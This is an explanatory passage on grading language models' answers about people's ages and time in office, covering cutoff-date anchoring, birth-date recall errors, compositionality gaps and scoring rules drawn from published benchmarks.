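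When a model recalls the wrong birth date, the resulting age can be off by more than a year and can also go up on the wrong day. *Beyond Questions (2026)* gives two examples. One model gave Mikhail Pashnin's birth date as 11 May 1986, but the reference record has 11 May 1989, so his age would be three years too high on every date. Another gave 20 February 1984 for Jerome Messam, whose recorded birth date is 2 April 1985. His age would be two years too high from 20 February to 1 April and one year too high for the rest of the year.

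An age that stays at 54 may be a frozen value, or the model may have calculated it from an assumed current date that the prompt did not change. A sweep with an invented person, such as the fictional architect, can distinguish the two cases.

The grader should look at the whole row of answers instead of comparing two, because changing the date can alter an answer by accident. The dates should also stay within a few years of the present, since some models refused to answer when the prompt contained a distant date.

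### The pattern across many people

Using the same assumed present date for everyone produces a predictable pattern of age errors. If that date is 18 months behind the reference date, everyone has a birthday in the first 12 of those months, and half have another in the remaining six, assuming birthdays are spread evenly over the year. Half of the ages are then one year too low, and the other half are two years too low.

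For any other gap, let L be its length in years, n the number of whole years in it and f the remaining fraction. A share 1 − f of the ages is n years too low, and a share f is n + 1 years too low. The average shortfall is

n(1 − f) + (n + 1)f = n + f = L

A grader can therefore average the errors to estimate how far a model's assumed date is behind the real one. For the governor's model, the average should be 1.43 years, the time from 30 June 2025 to 5 December 2026.

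If the grader sorts the people by birthday, the group whose ages are two years too low starts the day after the assumed date. With fifty evenly spread birthdays, the grader could place that date to within about a week if the model works from one exact date.

A model might instead assume only that the year is 2025 and subtract the birth year from it. On 5 December 2026 this would make about 93 per cent of the ages one year too low. The ages of people born from 6 to 31 December would be right, because they would not yet have had their 2026 birthday.

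The other faults should look different:

| Fault | Direction of the error | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed present of 30 June 2025 | Too low | One or two years, depending on the birthday |
| Misremembered birth dates | Too high or too low | Different for each person |
| No birthday check | Too high | One year, only for people whose birthday is still to come |
| Frozen values | Too low | Different for each person, depending on the article's date |

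Recall errors should fall on both sides of the correct value because a model can put a birth too early or too late. But they may not split evenly, and the birth date is too early in both examples from *Beyond Questions*.

A frozen age that was correct when published, before the cutoff, is at least as far below the correct age as one calculated for the cutoff date. Frozen ages should therefore vary more than anchored ones, and some should be many years too low.

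When one model has both anchoring and recall errors, the people with wrong birth dates stand out. If the governor's model had Pashnin's birth year as 1986, it would give his age on 30 June 2025 as 39. His correct age on 5 December 2026 is 37, so the model's answer would be two years too high, while nearly all its other ages would be too low. Adding today's date to the prompt would correct most of the other ages but make his worse, because the model would answer 40.

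### Correct parts and a wrong whole

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that models often fail to combine facts they can recall separately, which is why the fourth row of the decision table matters. In one task, a model received a song title and had to give the artist's birth year. For "Heartbreak Hotel", it had to get from the song to Elvis Presley and then to 1935. Before each question, it saw ten examples with answers.

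They measured the *compositionality gap*:

gap = share of items with the final answer wrong, among items where the model gets every separate step right

The table shows the combined gap on four tasks, one of which asked for the birth years of book authors.

| Model | Gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72 |
| Llama 3 405B | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 49 |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 |
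| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31 |

The gap narrowed as the Llama models grew, but not from the 70-billion-parameter version to the instruction-trained 405-billion-parameter version. The reasoning models had smaller gaps than the other models from the same companies. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and calculating an age takes only one recalled date and a subtraction, so current models may do much better with ages.

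Other experiments found the same kind of failure. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure (2026)*, a model could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but when one question combined the two steps, it always failed for a held-out group of people. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages? (2026)* reports failure rates of up to 18 per cent on two-step questions when the model had answered both steps correctly.

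A grader who saw only the governor's correct birth date and a wrong age would probably suspect anchoring. Including today's date in the question tests that explanation. If the age is still wrong, the model already has both dates it needs, and asking it to write out the birth date and the subtraction before giving the age is more likely to help.

### Separate answers and the original claim

A model's answers to the five questions may not show how it produced the age. It might write "the 55-year-old governor" in a profile without using her birth date, then give the wrong birth date when asked.

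Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs that models sometimes skip a step in this way. They studied the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. When the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish answer. But the method detected no trace of a film director's name when the model had to give the director's birth year from the film, even when the answer was correct. The logit lens can miss information that the model stores in another form, but a second method and an experiment that altered the activations supported the finding.

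Madhwal and colleagues also found cases in which a model gave the right final answer directly but failed when it worked through the steps. A wrong birth date therefore shows that the model has a recall problem, but doesn't prove that this problem caused the answer of 55.

The grader can get more direct evidence by requesting the profile again, once with only today's date added and once with only the birth date added. If the age changes to 56 only when the prompt includes the birth date, the model was missing that date or not using it. This test shows a developer which addition fixes the error, but not how the model produced the first answer.

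The grader also needs a dated record to compare the answers with. Madhwal and colleagues examined cases in which leading models gave one answer directly and a different one when working step by step, and in 67 per cent of those cases both answers were wrong. Consistent answers don't prove that a model is right either, because it can give 1971 as the governor's birth year in every session whether or not that is correct.

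A grader who stops at the first matching row of the decision table can miss other errors. A model that gets the answer wrong even when given both dates may also have the wrong birth date and an outdated date for today. The grader should therefore always check the model's answers for the birth date and today's date against the record, and report each error.

### Scoring ages and terms of office

Some responses contain true information but no current age. The grading rules in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, help with these cases. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response counts as not attempted if it lacks the required information but does not contradict the answer key.

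The table applies those rules to the governor on 5 December 2026 and adds a label that keeps useful partial answers separate from refusals.

| Response | Grade | Added label |
|---|---|---|
| "56" | Correct | None |
| "54" | Incorrect | Outdated |
| "54 as of mid-2025" | Not attempted | True at the stated date |
| "Born on 14 September 1970" | Not attempted | Correct birth date |
| "55 or 56" | Not attempted | Correct age included |
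| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Abstention |

The grader has to check the stated date as well as the number. For a woman who turned 55 in September 2025, "54 as of mid-2025" is true, but "54 as of October 2025" is false. A correct birth date should not count as an age, but it should get more credit than "I don't know" because the user can work out the age from it.

Whether abstaining pays depends on the scoring formula. Haas and colleagues combine C, the share of all questions that a model gets right, with A, the share it gets right among those it attempts:

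F1 = 2CA / (C + A)

On their benchmark, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5 per cent of the questions and got 54.1 per cent of those right. GPT-4o attempted 97.0 per cent and got 35.5 per cent of those right, but its F1 score was higher, at 34.9 compared with 28.3. A developer who cares most about avoiding false ages might still prefer Claude Opus 4. The grader should report all these figures, because F1 alone doesn't show how often a model attempts an answer or how often its attempts are right.

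Graders also need to count refusals separately from answers that the grading software can't read. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) asked models for dated numbers in Norwegian law, including tax rates and age limits. It put both kinds of response in one "uninterpretable" class, which held 94.0 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers in the first run. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model declined to answer or failed to follow the required format.

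When the birth date is known, an age should match the answer key exactly. Haas and colleagues require an exact match for small counts, and their example questions include the 30-year age gap between the artist George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. They allow about 1 per cent either way for some numbers between 51 and 10,000, but even under that rule, 56 would be the only whole number accepted as the age of a 56-year-old.

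If the record has only a birth year, the grader should accept both possible ages, such as 55 and 56 for someone born in 1970. A tolerance of one year either side of 56 would be too wide because it would also accept 57. The anchoring test should exclude people whose records have only a birth year, because an age one year too low could pass.

A tolerance of one day is reasonable for a term of office given in years and days. P. N. Bhagwati was chief justice of India from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986. Haas and colleagues give the answer as 1 year and 161 days but accept 1 year and 160 to 162 days. Counting both the first and last day gives 1 year and 162 days.

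Before scoring a claim about how long someone has been in office, the grader has to check that the person still holds the office. *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi, 2026) gives an example plan for answering "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?". The plan first looks up the current chief executive and checks whether it is Musk. It then looks up his start date and today's date and calculates the difference. If he is not the chief executive, the plan reports that the question does not apply.

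Without this check, the five questions can produce a false diagnosis. Suppose the governor resigned on 1 February 2026. Her time in office stopped at 3 completed years, but a model that receives only her start date and today's date will correctly subtract them and answer 4. The grader would record an arithmetic error, although the prompt left out her resignation. For former office-holders, the question that supplies all the dates must include the date the term ended.

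The recall question also has to cover both dates. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models (2025)* describes a model that correctly listed a politician's seat in the Swedish parliament but gave the wrong dates for it.

If the governor had died at 55, the statement "she is 55" would be false even though the number is correct, and the grader should record it as a recall error.

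### Fifty wrong ages from one fault

Suppose a grader asks for fifty people's ages without giving a date, and all fifty answers are too low because the model assumes that it is June 2025. The errors share one cause, so they are not independent. If they were, the grader could be 95 per cent confident that the model gets more than 94 per cent of ages wrong. Asking about fifty more people would show little about whether the model assumes the same date under a different prompt.

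Nicolaysen's benchmark has a similar problem because many of its questions are about the same legal provision in different years. The 880 questions in the main set form only 96 such series. To estimate the uncertainty, Nicolaysen repeatedly drew random samples of whole series instead of single questions, which keeps related answers together and usually gives a wider margin of error. For an anchoring error, the related answers are all the ages that a model gives under one prompt, so the grader should vary the prompt as well as the people.

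The results should include both the share of wrong ages and the number of separate faults. If a model gives users fifty wrong ages, a developer might correct them all by adding the current date to the prompt. Fifty different wrong birth dates would produce the same error rate but take much more work to fix.

### The penalty for an age that was once true

Graders could reasonably disagree about whether to penalize a model less for answering 54, which was once the governor's age, than for inventing a number. The outdated age is still somewhat informative, because a reader who knows it was right in June 2025 can work out her birth year to within a year. The error may also be easy to correct by adding today's date to the prompt.

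Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether it was naming a former office-holder or someone who had never held the post. The AUROC was at least 0.89 in all six models. This suggests that outdated and fabricated names involve different internal states, and that a grader who gave them the same label would lose useful information.

However, users cannot see those internal states. Both kinds of answer can be equally fluent, and Elbadry and colleagues found that the models' fact-retrieval process was nearly the same for both. An outdated age can also do more harm than the size of the error suggests, for example if a model says that someone who has turned 18 is 17.

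A lower penalty for outdated answers causes a problem with ages because any answer that is too low was once right. For the governor, who is 56, an answer of 30 would get the lower penalty despite being 26 years off, while an answer of 57 would get the full penalty for being one year off.

How a grader defines an outdated answer can strongly affect the result. In the second run, Nicolaysen tested whether models gave more outdated answers for legal values that took effect after their training cutoff. When a match with any earlier value counted as outdated, the outdated share across five models was 17.8 percentage points higher for these values than for the others. But these values also had more predecessors, about 8 to 10 on average compared with about 6, so a random guess was more likely to match one. When only the most recent predecessor counted, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with a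 95 per cent interval from −3.6 to 12.7.

For the governor, that stricter rule would count only 55 as outdated and miss 54, the age a model would give if it treated its cutoff as the present. A better rule for ages would count every age from the cutoff up to, but not including, the current one, which here means 54 and 55. It would still miss a frozen 53 from a 2024 article, so the grader would need the date sweep to identify that error.

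The case for equal penalties is stronger for ages than for names. The grader can still use the "outdated" label to look for the cause and report the size of each error separately. A lower penalty for outdated answers is easier to defend for names, because a random guess is unlikely to match a former office-holder. But a user who relies on a former governor's name will still write to the wrong person.
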